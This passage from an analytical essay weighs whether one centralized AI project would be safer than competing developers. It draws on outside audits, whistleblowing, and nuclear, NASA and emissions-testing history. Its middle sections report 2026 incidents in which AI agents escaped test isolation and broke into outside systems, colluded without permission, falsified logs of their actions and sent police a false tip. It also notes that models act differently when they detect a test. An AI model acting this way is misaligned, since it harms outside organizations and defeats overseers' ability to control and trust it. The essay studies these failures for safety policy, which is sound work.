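Outside researchers would also be unable to repeat the project's experiments or improve on its methods. The government could clear some of them to review the project's work, but it would choose the reviewers, and they might need permission to publish. Everyone else would have to base their criticism on what the project had made public.

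A private monopoly can keep trade secrets and require its staff to sign confidentiality agreements, but outsiders can still buy access to its products and publish what they find. This check disappears if the monopoly keeps its best models to itself.

A developer can protect its secrets without excluding every outsider. Brundage and colleagues propose that some auditors examine the most sensitive material at the developer's offices and that the public receive a redacted report. They distinguish four levels of assurance, and only at the highest could auditors rule out serious deception by the developer. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, so for now even auditors with good access have to trust some of what the developer tells them.

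### How much layers of review add

Suppose a developer's internal review misses 20% of serious flaws. Two outside groups then examine the model, and each misses half of the flaws, independently of the other and of the internal review. All three reviews together miss 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%, of the flaws. A model with 20 serious flaws would reach the public with an average of one flaw after all three reviews, compared with four after the internal review alone.

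Suppose one of the outside groups is a rival developer and the other is an independent evaluator. A merger removes the rival, which doubles the share of flaws that get through from 5% to 10%. If the evaluator also loses access or skill and now misses 75% of flaws, the share rises to 15%.

Finding a flaw also helps only if the developer fixes it. Internal review misses 20 of every hundred flaws, and the two outside reviews together find 15 of those. If the developer ignores 40% of the outside findings, the release still has six known flaws, along with the five that nobody found.

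These figures overstate the benefit if reviewers share blind spots. Suppose 10 of every 100 serious flaws are ones no reviewer can find, while each reviewer's overall miss rate stays the same. Internal review misses those 10 and another 10 that outsiders could find. Each outside review misses 50, the 10 hidden flaws and 40 of the other 90. The chance that both outside groups miss a flaw they could have found is (40/90)², or about 20%, so they miss about two of the 10 findable flaws that internal review missed. In total, 12% of serious flaws reach the public instead of 5%.

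More generally, if a share *s* of flaws is hidden from everyone, the share that gets through is:

*s* + (0.2 − *s*) × [(0.5 − *s*)/(1 − *s*)]²

| Flaws hidden from every reviewer | Flaws that get through all three reviews | Flaws stopped by the outside reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 15% |
| 5% | 8.4% | 11.6% |
| 10% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 15% | 15.8% | 4.2% |
| 20% | 20% | 0% |

Nobody has measured how much the blind spots of real AI reviewers overlap, but there is reason to expect some. Bengio, Clare and colleagues warn in the *International AI Safety Report* (2026) that models increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations and behave differently when they detect a test. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test could pass all three reviews.

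Outside review is most useful when reviewers use different methods. Rival companies that develop their own tests may provide some of that variety. After a merger, their staff would probably adopt the same tests and learn from the same mistakes, and evaluators who later hired them might then miss the same problems.

### Checks that depend on the project's consent

A government could try to replace the lost checks, for example with a panel of outside scientists who have full access to a single project. Forethought points out that such arrangements would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". The government could abolish its panel much more easily than it could remove a competitor's interest in exposing flaws. Forethought also asks what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring the rules.

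A broader argument against a single project is that its leaders might no longer need anyone else's cooperation. Most people behave reasonably well partly because they need the cooperation of others, who can criticize them or refuse to work with them. Without that restraint, leaders may come to see reckless decisions as responsible ones. The position could also attract people who want power for its own sake. Even if the leaders remained benevolent, everyone else would depend on their goodwill.

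This argument applies less strongly to a coalition of many countries, especially one that citizens support and can oversee. It also doesn't show that a few competing developers would be enough, since they could collude. And it gives little indication of how often or how quickly power would corrupt a project's leaders.

### Whether one project would be easier to oversee

Supporters of centralization can reply that competitors hide problems too. Fortune (2025) reported that Google and OpenAI, like xAI, had been criticized over their safety reports, after releasing models before the reports due with them. Separate companies also keep their methods secret from each other, while a merger would let all their engineers examine the same code and test results.

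An overseer needs that kind of internal evidence to find a flaw before release, and rivals rarely have it. The reply is therefore strong for flaws that do not show up in ordinary use. But the engineers who gained access through a merger would work for the project and no longer be outsiders. The reply is weaker for missing safety reports, which are easier to notice when other developers publish theirs.

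A regulator with limited staff might also oversee one project better than several. A regulator with 50 inspectors could assign only 10 to each of five companies, but it could assign all 50 to a single project, where they could learn its systems in detail. Brundage and colleagues note that governments struggle to recruit enough AI experts and keep up with new models, so this could be a considerable advantage.

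The inspectors would still have to judge whether the project had done enough. If its managers said another month of testing would find nothing, inspectors who oversaw five companies might know of one that had tested longer and found several flaws. Inspectors who had seen only one project would have to rely on its managers' estimate or run the extra tests themselves. The merger would therefore give inspectors better access but less of the experience they need to interpret the evidence.

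A state project would also answer to legislators, who can cut its budget and demand testimony, and to inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct inside US government departments. Both have formal powers that competitors lack. But the president can dismiss an inspector general, and legislators from the president's party may not want to expose a failure before an election.

Legislators would also need technical advice. If the project's work were classified, they could discuss it only with people who had clearance, many of whom might work for the project or hope to. When the director told a committee that the safety tests had found nothing serious, its members might have no independent expert to ask whether better tests existed.

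## Models used only inside the project, and the insiders who could object

A single project could use its best model for months without selling it. Legislators can ask about a model that the public uses, but they may not know that this more capable one exists. The people most likely to notice a problem would then be the project's own employees.

### Why a single project might not sell its best model

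A sole developer gains little by replacing a model that already sells well. A new model might raise its income from $10 billion a month to $12 billion, but serving it might take extra chips that would be worth $3 billion a month if used for research. In that case, the developer would do better to keep the chips for research. If rivals sold models as good as the old one, it might earn only $4 billion a month. Selling the new model would then add $8 billion, more than the chips are worth for research, so the developer would release it.

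A project with a foreign rival has another reason to keep its models secret, because the rival could study and copy any model it released. Using models for research also becomes more valuable as AI gets better at research, since a model that helps build its successor extends the project's lead. A state project also might not need customers.

Keeping a model inside the project prevents some harm, because criminals cannot misuse a model they cannot reach. But *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that a catastrophe could begin during training or internal use. For example, a spy could steal the model, or its developers could lose control of it.

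Internal models may also run with weaker safeguards than public ones. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how often the company's models attack computer infrastructure during cybersecurity exercises. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the models ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses.

### Fewer users and a wider gap

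A model with few users has fewer people to notice its faults. If a fault appears once in ten million tasks and the project's staff give the model a million tasks a month, they have about a 10% chance of encountering it in a given month. Customers who gave it a billion tasks a month would encounter it about 100 times. They would also suffer the consequences, so public use is a poor way to discover a fault that could cause irreversible harm. But a gradual release would reveal far more ordinary faults than internal use would.

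Secrecy could also leave everyone else without the means to defend themselves. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) argues that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, for instance to repair software flaws before attackers exploit them. The leading companies have been within a few months of each other for the past couple of years. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months will mean a much larger difference in ability. For example, if a developer's models made its research ten times as fast, a three-month lead would amount to 30 months of progress at today's pace.

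A company in that position could keep its best AI to itself and, in Cotra's view, might develop weapons that threaten the US military. Whether this happens depends on how fast AI improves once it can do most AI research. It could happen without a merger, though a merger would remove the domestic companies most likely to follow closely behind. Cotra recognizes that keeping several companies at a similar level would leave each less time for safety work, and is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally.

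### Harm from models nobody had released

Four incidents in 2026 show that a model can harm outsiders before its release or during a test unrelated to customers.

In July, OpenAI models that were supposed to be isolated during cybersecurity tests reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The main one was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and made it public on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day without realizing that its models were responsible, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI realized this on July 20, after one of its own security alerts, and disclosed its involvement a day later.

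OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. An outside partner's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. The earliest cases dated from April, and the two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that a wider search brought the count to four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner.

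Another Claude model submitted a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police on July 18, during a test on randomly chosen websites. Anthropic found the tip in its logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police had not noticed it either and criticized the company for the delay.

The fourth incident happened at an outside evaluator, the UK government's AI Security Institute. From July 25 to 28, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorized action against real people and organizations during its tests. The institute found 19 instances in 122 test attempts and knew of no resulting harm, according to the report quoted by Willison (2026) in *Incident Report*.

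| Incident | Began | Who found it | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | July 10–11 | Hugging Face, within a week | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI |
| Claude in a partner's tests | April | Anthropic, July 24 | July 30 |
| Claude's false police tip | July 18 | Anthropic, September 28 | October 9 |
| UK institute's tests | July 25 | The institute, by August 3 | August 4 |

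Once the developers knew what had happened, they disclosed it within about two weeks. Discovery took much longer in the two Anthropic cases, and in one of them Anthropic started looking only because a competitor had published an embarrassing account of a failure of its own. A single project would have no domestic competitor to prompt such a search. A victim could still complain, as Hugging Face did, but most of the other victims did not know they had a reason to.

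These incidents all happened in a competitive industry, which also counts against the view that competition prevents carelessness. Afterwards, though, OpenAI paused some training and delayed a model while its rivals kept working, so a pause was possible despite competition.

### What outside investigators added

OpenAI let three outsiders study the Hugging Face incident at its offices for six days. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), gave the public a much clearer idea of the incident's scale. About 1,200 AI agents (copies of a model working on separate tasks) had communicated without permission, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly focused on how the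 test's automatic scorer worked. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some records of their own actions. The investigators found only small, obvious falsifications but could not rule out subtler ones, which matters to anyone who plans to supervise models by reading their logs.

The investigation improved as the outside investigators gained more access. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and provided about 285 transcripts. It then invited them back twice and provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, including some from the first set, and they substantially revised their findings.

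OpenAI also limited Wijk and colleagues to events from June 26 to July 13, and the agreement excluded how the behavior had arisen in training, how well the safeguards had worked and whether the company's planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed some context about how it had trained the main model. The investigators accepted no payment and wrote that, apart from the omissions they pointed out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. The Decoder reported that METR would like future investigations to trace such behavior to its causes, which could take weeks or months.

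The investigators also depended on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. There was too much evidence for anyone to read in six days, so they had Sol analyze most of it, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Investigators of a single project would have no other domestic model of similar ability to check their model's analysis.

### Whether EU law covers internal testing

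The European Union's AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. In those incidents, the models reached real organizations, although the companies had not meant to test them on any.

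The EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their security, monitoring and use of outside evaluators after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). In early December, the European Commission was still assessing their replies. It could open formal investigations that month, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

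How broad the exemption is matters more for a single project than for today's companies, which eventually sell most of their models and then have to comply. If it is broad, a project that never put its best model on the market might avoid the Act's safety requirements for that model indefinitely.

### How a warning can fail to reach the top

If neither the public nor a regulator can see a model, safety depends on employees who notice a problem and managers who act on it. Hastings-Woodhouse expects technical staff to learn of new dangers first. An engineer has to recognize the danger and tell the safety team, which has to convince the project's leaders. The leaders then have to tell the board or, in a state project, the minister.

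At OpenAI, warnings about models in testing did not get far up the hierarchy. An internal team saw models communicating and reaching the internet without permission in late May. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced it to the models' communications but let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company opened a security investigation after an outage on July 4, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible did not know about the models' message board or understand its significance. They fixed the flaws they knew of and let the tests resume, and the break-in at Hugging Face began within days.

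This can happen without anyone hiding anything. The people who saw the first signs did not realize how serious they were, and the people with the authority to stop the tests had incomplete information. OpenAI had an automated system for monitoring its models' reasoning but had not applied it to these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

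False alarms make it easier to dismiss a real one. If monitors raise 200 alerts a week and only two are serious, a reviewer who dismisses every alert is right 99% of the time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training tasks, so those tasks stayed in use longer. By spring 2026, the company was producing training tasks faster than it could check them.

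People higher up are more likely to block a warning because it is unwelcome. A head of safety who asks for a delay may be asking the director to miss a deadline, and the director usually decides what the board sees. A minister who has promised a launch may not want a written warning, and may not know enough to question a reassuring summary. If three people must each relay a warning and each does so 80% of the time, it reaches the board only 51% of the time. Adding a separate route, such as the dissent channel that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, would raise this to 76% if that route worked half the time and failed independently of the first.

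Putting the burden of proof on those who want to continue can also help. In June, the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity that triggered it unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. However, the company's leaders can change this rule at any time.

### Employees with nowhere else to go

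An employee who objects to a decision and cannot persuade a manager can resign or tell outsiders. Resigning costs less when other companies want the same skills. A researcher who earns $1 million a year might lose almost nothing by moving to a rival. If their employer ran the only frontier project and the next-best job paid $300,000, resigning would cost them $700,000 a year and end their work on frontier models.

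The employer would also have less to fear from a resignation. At present, a researcher who leaves a company may join a competitor or start one. A group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. If a government allowed only one project to train frontier models, dissatisfied staff could no longer leave to start a competitor.

Telling outsiders would be riskier too. A whistleblower fired by one company today may find work at another, but a single project could shut a critic out of the whole field. The law may not do much to protect people who warn about a disaster that hasn't happened. One US law for employees of government contractors protects a safety warning only if it concerns a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to demonstrate for a model whose abilities nobody fully understands. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking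 out would make a catastrophe less likely.

Employees who objected as a group might still have leverage, because a single project would employ nearly everyone in the country who knew how to train a frontier model and could not replace them by hiring from a rival. If a few hundred resigned together, work might stop. Objectors with nowhere else to go might also stay and argue, whereas today they would leave for a more cautious company. Centralization therefore weakens individual employees more than it weakens a large group, but most safety concerns start with a few people, who would first have to form such a group.

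### OpenAI's board in November 2023

After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, the staff showed how powerful employees can be as a group. The nonprofit board controlled the company, and investors had no seats on it. The directors said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to take the offer unless the board resigned. Within five days Altman had returned, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board.

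One reading is that a board's legal power means little if staff and investors oppose the board. OpenAI's directors could fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, but most of the company's value lay in people who could leave. Many of them also had money at stake because OpenAI was arranging a sale of employee shares that valued the company at $86 billion. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, the board also lacked the facts it needed to supervise him.

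Others doubt that the crisis shows much about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The board also explained its decision badly, and employees might have reacted differently if it had shown them evidence that a particular model was dangerous. The episode therefore does not prove that a board could never block a release.

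The crisis might have ended differently if there had been only one AI project. Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff was credible because it had the chips and the rights to use OpenAI's technology. Without such an employer, staff could only have threatened to stop working, and the board might have held out. Holding out would be good for safety if the board were more cautious than the director, but bad if the board were protecting a reckless director whom the staff wanted to remove. In a state project, a president or minister who disliked the board's decision might appoint a new board.

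### The comparison with nuclear launch authority

If nobody below the top can stop a release, the director's position begins to resemble the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Gibbons thinks the comparison is a useful warning against giving one person so much responsibility. Some members of Congress want to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, polls suggest that most Americans are uncomfortable with sole authority, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree.

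The usual justification for sole authority is that a president may have only minutes to respond to an attack. A developer deciding whether to release a model normally has weeks, so there is much less reason to leave the decision to one person. Today's chief executives also have less authority than the comparison implies. Their boards can dismiss them, at least on paper, and none of them can decide what the other companies do. The head of a single project would decide for the whole country, and if that person reported to the president, the president could make the final decision on AI as well as the decision to launch.

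The comparison with nuclear launch fits internal use least well. A launch requires an explicit order, but a model can come into use gradually as staff give it more tasks and wider access. On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff could let a test continue without asking the chief executive. A rule requiring two people to approve every release would not have applied to that decision.

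## What other monopolies and state-run hazardous programs show

The closest evidence on how a single AI project would behave comes from other organizations that did dangerous work with few or no domestic rivals. These include secret weapons programs, as well as water utilities and power plants, which are numerous enough for researchers to compare statistically. Governments survived the nuclear arms race, but what happened inside the nuclear programs is less reassuring. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, warns that people who turn to history in uncertain times often pick stories with a reassuring end, such as the arms race.

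### The Manhattan Project without a German rival

Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in 2025, as Gibbons recounts. The original project began as a race to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. In late 1944, an Allied intelligence team in Strasbourg found documents showing that German scientists were nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, left that December because he had joined to counter the German threat, but almost everyone else stayed. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, testified in 1954 that its staff had never tried harder to speed up the work than in the months between Germany's surrender and the bombing of Hiroshima.

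By then the project had other reasons to hurry. The war with Japan continued, and many scientists hoped the bomb would end it. The project had also cost nearly $2 billion, and James Byrnes, who ran the wartime mobilization office, warned President Roosevelt in March 1945 that it would face relentless investigation if it failed. President Truman wanted to know whether the bomb worked before negotiating with Stalin at Potsdam, and the first test, Trinity, took place the day before the conference opened.

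The project therefore did not use its lead to slow down. But many people were dying every month of the war, so its leaders had a better reason to hurry than the leaders of an AI project would have in peacetime.

The Manhattan Project's handling of radioactive fallout is easier to criticize. A few weeks before the Trinity test, two Los Alamos physicists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, warned that the explosion could drop radioactive dust on people nearby. The army kept troops ready for an evacuation but did not warn residents, because that would have revealed the test. Afterwards, monitors measured high radiation near ranches about 20 miles away. The army evacuated nobody and told newspapers that an ammunition store had exploded. Researchers working for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later concluded that radiation in some public areas had reached about 10,000 times the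 level now allowed. In 2020, the National Cancer Institute estimated that the fallout had caused perhaps several hundred cancers. Congress did not extend compensation to New Mexico's downwind residents until 2025.

The Manhattan Project was more careful about a danger its own members shared than about fallout. Before the Trinity test, its physicists calculated whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire, and correctly ruled this out. Fallout mostly threatened ranchers who did not know the project existed, and they were not warned. This fits the hazard externality in Gan's model, although secrecy would explain the lack of a warning equally well.

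Kodak was one of the first outsiders to detect the fallout. In 1945, its customers complained that their X-ray film was fogged. Julian Webb, a Kodak physicist, traced the damage to radioactive cardboard from a mill in Indiana, more than 1,000 miles from the test. Kodak had its own laboratory and was losing money because of the contamination, so it had the skill and the motive to investigate.

A single AI project could also work in secret and have a president waiting for its results. But anyone with the right instruments can measure fallout, whereas a victim of an AI model may notice nothing unusual, as happened when Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. The size of the explosion also limited the harm from one nuclear test, while a model that escaped or leaked could be copied without limit.

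### The Atomic Energy Commission as promoter and regulator

After the war, Congress moved the nuclear program to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. From 1954, the commission had to promote civilian nuclear power as well as regulate it, and it continued to make nuclear weapons.

The commission sometimes withheld evidence that could have hurt the industry. In the mid-1960s, it updated an earlier study of the worst possible reactor accident and estimated up to 45,000 deaths. It did not release the update until 1973, when outsiders demanded it under the Freedom of Information Act.

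Courts had trouble checking the commission too. Ranchers in Utah sued the government over thousands of sheep that died after nuclear tests in 1953, and lost in 1956. In 1982, the judge who had ruled against them found that the government had deceived the court by withholding evidence, but an appeals court overturned that finding.

Outsiders had more success with reactor licenses because the law gave them a right to take part in hearings. In small tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency cooling water failed to reach a simulated reactor core. Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, used the licensing process to challenge the commission's assurances about cooling systems. At hearings that began in 1972 and lasted more than a year, engineers from the commission's own laboratories testified that they also had doubts. The commission then tightened its rules.

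Some statistical evidence suggests that such scrutiny was worth the delay. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) compares US reactors by how long regulators took to review their applications for an operating license. Reactors with longer reviews later had fewer reportable safety events, even after adjustment for many other differences. State governments that took part in licensing contributed to the delays, and a one-standard-deviation increase in their participation was associated with a 9% longer wait. The safety finding is a correlation, so the longer reviews may not have caused the improvement. Owners that took longer over their applications might also have run their reactors more carefully.

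In 1974, Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, giving the development of nuclear power to one new agency and safety regulation to another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. This removed a conflict of interest, but the regulator did not have enough staff. According to *Can Nuclear Power Compete* (Rothwell, 1992), a rapidly changing industry and a series of accidents overwhelmed its staff. A fire damaged the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, and a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979.

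Inspectors' skill seems to make a small difference. *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* (Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, 2025) found that plants far from a regional regulatory office tended to get less experienced inspectors. Doubling an inspector's experience raised a plant's scores on staff emergency training by 0.3 percentage points. Training scores measure safety only indirectly, and the finding does not show how much worse a plant would be with no outside inspectors.

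The commission is a good precedent for an AI agency that has to promote the technology it regulates, but not for a single AI developer. Several companies built American reactors, and many utilities owned them. Regulators could also order changes to a reactor after it had opened, and Three Mile Island became national news within hours. If an AI project used a faulty model internally, regulators might not find out in time to order changes.

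### The weapons plants that regulated themselves

The plants that made plutonium and other materials for nuclear weapons resemble a state AI project more closely. The Atomic Energy Commission, and later the Department of Energy, owned the plants, set their safety rules and judged whether the contractors running them complied. The work was secret, and its purpose was to stay ahead of a foreign rival.

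In December 1949, the Hanford plant in Washington state deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine into the air, in an experiment connected with detecting Soviet plutonium production. People living downwind did not find out until 1986. In 1988, the public learned of about 30 serious incidents at the Savannah River reactors in South Carolina, some of which had happened three decades earlier.

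The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led the US government to ask a National Research Council panel to examine its production reactors. In 1987, the panel criticized the Department of Energy for relying too heavily on its contractors for safety. Congress responded in 1988 by creating the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a group of five experts outside the department.

The board can inspect the plants, see classified information and publish recommendations, which the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject. It cannot fine anyone or close a plant, so its influence depends on access and publicity. In 2018, the Energy Department issued an order that limited the board's access to information and staff. Congress strengthened the board's legal right of access the following year.

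The board is evidence that a government can let outsiders examine a secret program without making its secrets public. But it came more than 40 years after the first plants opened, when the Cold War was nearly over and the Soviet threat no longer seemed to justify so much risk. By 2020, the department estimated that its remaining environmental cleanup would cost more than $500 billion. Future taxpayers will pay most of that, although they had no say in the decisions that caused it.

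An AI project might not have 40 years to correct its mistakes. Contaminated soil stays roughly where it is, and inspectors can still measure it decades later, but a dangerous model could spread or help build its successor long before Congress created a board to inspect it.

### NASA's two shuttle disasters

NASA's space shuttle program shows that schedule pressure can arise without a close rival. The shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended against launching below 53°F, and the forecast was much colder. NASA managers objected to the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it.

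The presidential inquiry, the Rogers Commission, found that Thiokol had overruled its engineers "in order to accommodate a major customer". NASA was the only buyer of the shuttle's boosters, so the company had a lot to lose by offending it. The NASA officials who gave final approval for the launch did not know that the engineers had objected, and nobody had invited a safety representative to the discussion.

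The commission also blamed the government's decision to make the shuttle its main way of reaching space, which had created a "relentless pressure on NASA to increase the flight rate". The agency had flown nine missions in 1985 and planned to reach 24 a year. With no adequate substitute for the shuttle, any delay also held up satellites that the military and other customers needed. NASA had some competition, since Europe's Ariane rockets also launched commercial satellites, but the commission was criticizing dependence on one launch system. A single AI project could face similar pressure if hospitals, companies and the armed forces all depended on its next model.

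NASA's managers thought the shuttle was far safer than its engineers did. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, reported that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The program lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights. The engineers' estimate implies about 1.1 losses over that many flights, while the managers' estimate implies about a 0.1% chance of even one.

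The second loss came on February 1, 2003, when *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch 16 days earlier. Engineers tried three times to get images of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. Foam had come off on more than 80% of the earlier flights with suitable pictures. It had never destroyed a shuttle, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem.

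The *Columbia* Accident Investigation Board found that engineers had been expected to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe. OpenAI's on-call staff in effect also required proof of danger when they let a test continue in June 2026.

NASA was not racing a competitor in 2003, but it had promised to complete a major stage of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004. Managers handed out a screensaver that counted down the days. The agency had reorganized its safety work after *Challenger*, but those reforms had not lasted, and the investigators found that its safety staff still depended on the shuttle program for much of their funding.

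NASA also had strong reasons to be careful, because the whole country could see its failures and the people at greatest risk were colleagues whom the managers knew. An AI project whose failures were secret and mostly hurt strangers would have less reason to be careful. NASA could also stop for repairs, and it grounded the shuttles for more than two years after each disaster. The second pause was easier because Russian spacecraft could still take crews to the space station. If a country depended on one AI project, its customers might have no alternative during a pause.

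### Whether public owners break more rules

Famous disasters are a biased sample because state programs that go well don't get inquiries. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) avoids this problem by comparing public and private US facilities subject to the same environmental laws. It covers 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. About 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities were publicly owned.

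They expected public facilities to break the rules more often. A private company can usually pay for new equipment by charging its customers more, while the manager of a public facility may need politicians to approve a price increase or a larger budget. Penalties are also less of a threat to public facilities. If a regulator fines a city's water department, the residents it is trying to protect end up paying, and it can't credibly threaten to close the only water supplier in town.

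The comparisons adjust for state, year, past violations and local income, among other things. This table combines the typical violation rates with the differences reported in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

| Type of violation | Average, public and private | Public compared with private |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, any violation during the year | 11% of facilities | 9% more likely |
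| Clean Air Act, high-priority violation | 5% of facilities | 20% more likely |
| Drinking water, health violations | 0.15 a year | 14% more |
| Drinking water, monitoring violations | 0.69 a year | 29% more likely |

The percentages make the differences look larger than they are. For each type of air pollution violation, public ownership adds about one violator per 100 facilities a year. The largest gap is in monitoring violations, which are failures to test the water or report the results. Konisky and Teodoro consider these a better measure of management than health violations, because a health violation may result from a polluted river that the utility cannot control.

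Regulators were also more lenient with public violators. According to a summary on an LSE blog, public power plants and hospitals that violated the Clean Air Act were 20% less likely than private ones to pay a fine, though only 1% less likely to be punished at all. Public water utilities were 3% less likely to face formal action.

A public body can also ask politicians to change the rules. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a court case over whether its Tellico Dam violated the Endangered Species Act. Congress then exempted the dam. A state AI project that failed a safety requirement might find it even easier to get an exemption, because it could argue that national security was at stake.

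However, public ownership does not always lead to worse compliance, and the kind of facility matters. In *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, Earnhart and Jacobson found that some government-owned wastewater facilities committed fewer pollution violations than private ones. In most of their results, government-owned facilities also responded more strongly to inspections and penalties. Earnhart and Jacobson suggest that managers may care about more than money.

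None of these comparisons tests centralization. A private water company is usually a local monopoly too, so the studies compare types of owner, not numbers of competitors. They also concern routine violations that regulators know how to measure and owners can usually correct. The people who drink the water may vote for the officials who supply it, but many of the people at risk from an American AI project would live abroad.

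### When competitors help customers cheat

Competition can also lead companies to break safety rules. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that it did so among garages that tested vehicle emissions in New York. The state licensed private garages to do the tests and fixed the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages could not attract customers by charging less, but they could attract them by passing cars that should have failed. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and the garage could then lose repair work worth far more than the test.

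Bennett and colleagues analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. They counted each garage's competitors within 0.2 miles and compared pass rates, adjusting for the car's model, age and mileage and for the neighborhood. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so this increase is equivalent to about one in 80 failing cars passing instead.

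Several details suggest that the garages were cheating and not just testing cleaner cars:

- Competitors made no difference to leniency at garages that tested only their owner's fleet, such as a city's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose.
- The effect was about 0.25 points for cars built before 2001, whose tests were easier to manipulate, and close to zero for newer ones.
- Garages in their first year responded about four times as strongly to each competitor as established ones, probably because they had few loyal customers.

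The first competitor had roughly three times the average effect. This resembles Gan's result that a developer's incentives change most when it gains its first rival, although the garages competed on leniency rather than speed.

The study supports part of the case for a single AI project. Customers may want a model that refuses fewer requests, even if the requests put others at risk, and a developer with no rivals could refuse those requests without losing the customers. But New York's garages were inspectors, so they are more like the independent evaluators that test AI models than like AI developers. If evaluators competed for developers' business, they might be tempted to give more favorable results, and merging the developers would not remove that temptation.

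Volkswagen also cheated on emissions tests by installing devices that detected when a car was being tested in a laboratory and changed how it ran. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes mathematical models in which fiercer competition leads to more cheating. It measures competition by each carmaker's market share and by how many similar cars a buyer could choose. AI models that behave differently during a test are a close parallel, except that Volkswagen's engineers intended the deception.

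Emissions fraud is also easier to correct than many AI failures would be. One dirty car does little damage, and the state can retest it or revoke the garage's license. New York audited every garage at least once in 2010 and revoked 66 licenses. Its auditors had a clearer standard for a correct test result than anyone has for a safe frontier model.

### Nuclear plants that had to earn a profit

If the pursuit of profit made companies careless, nuclear plants should have become less safe when their owners began selling electricity in competitive markets. About half of US commercial reactors went through this change in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Before then, regulated utilities owned them and charged prices based largely on their costs. The new owners received the market price.

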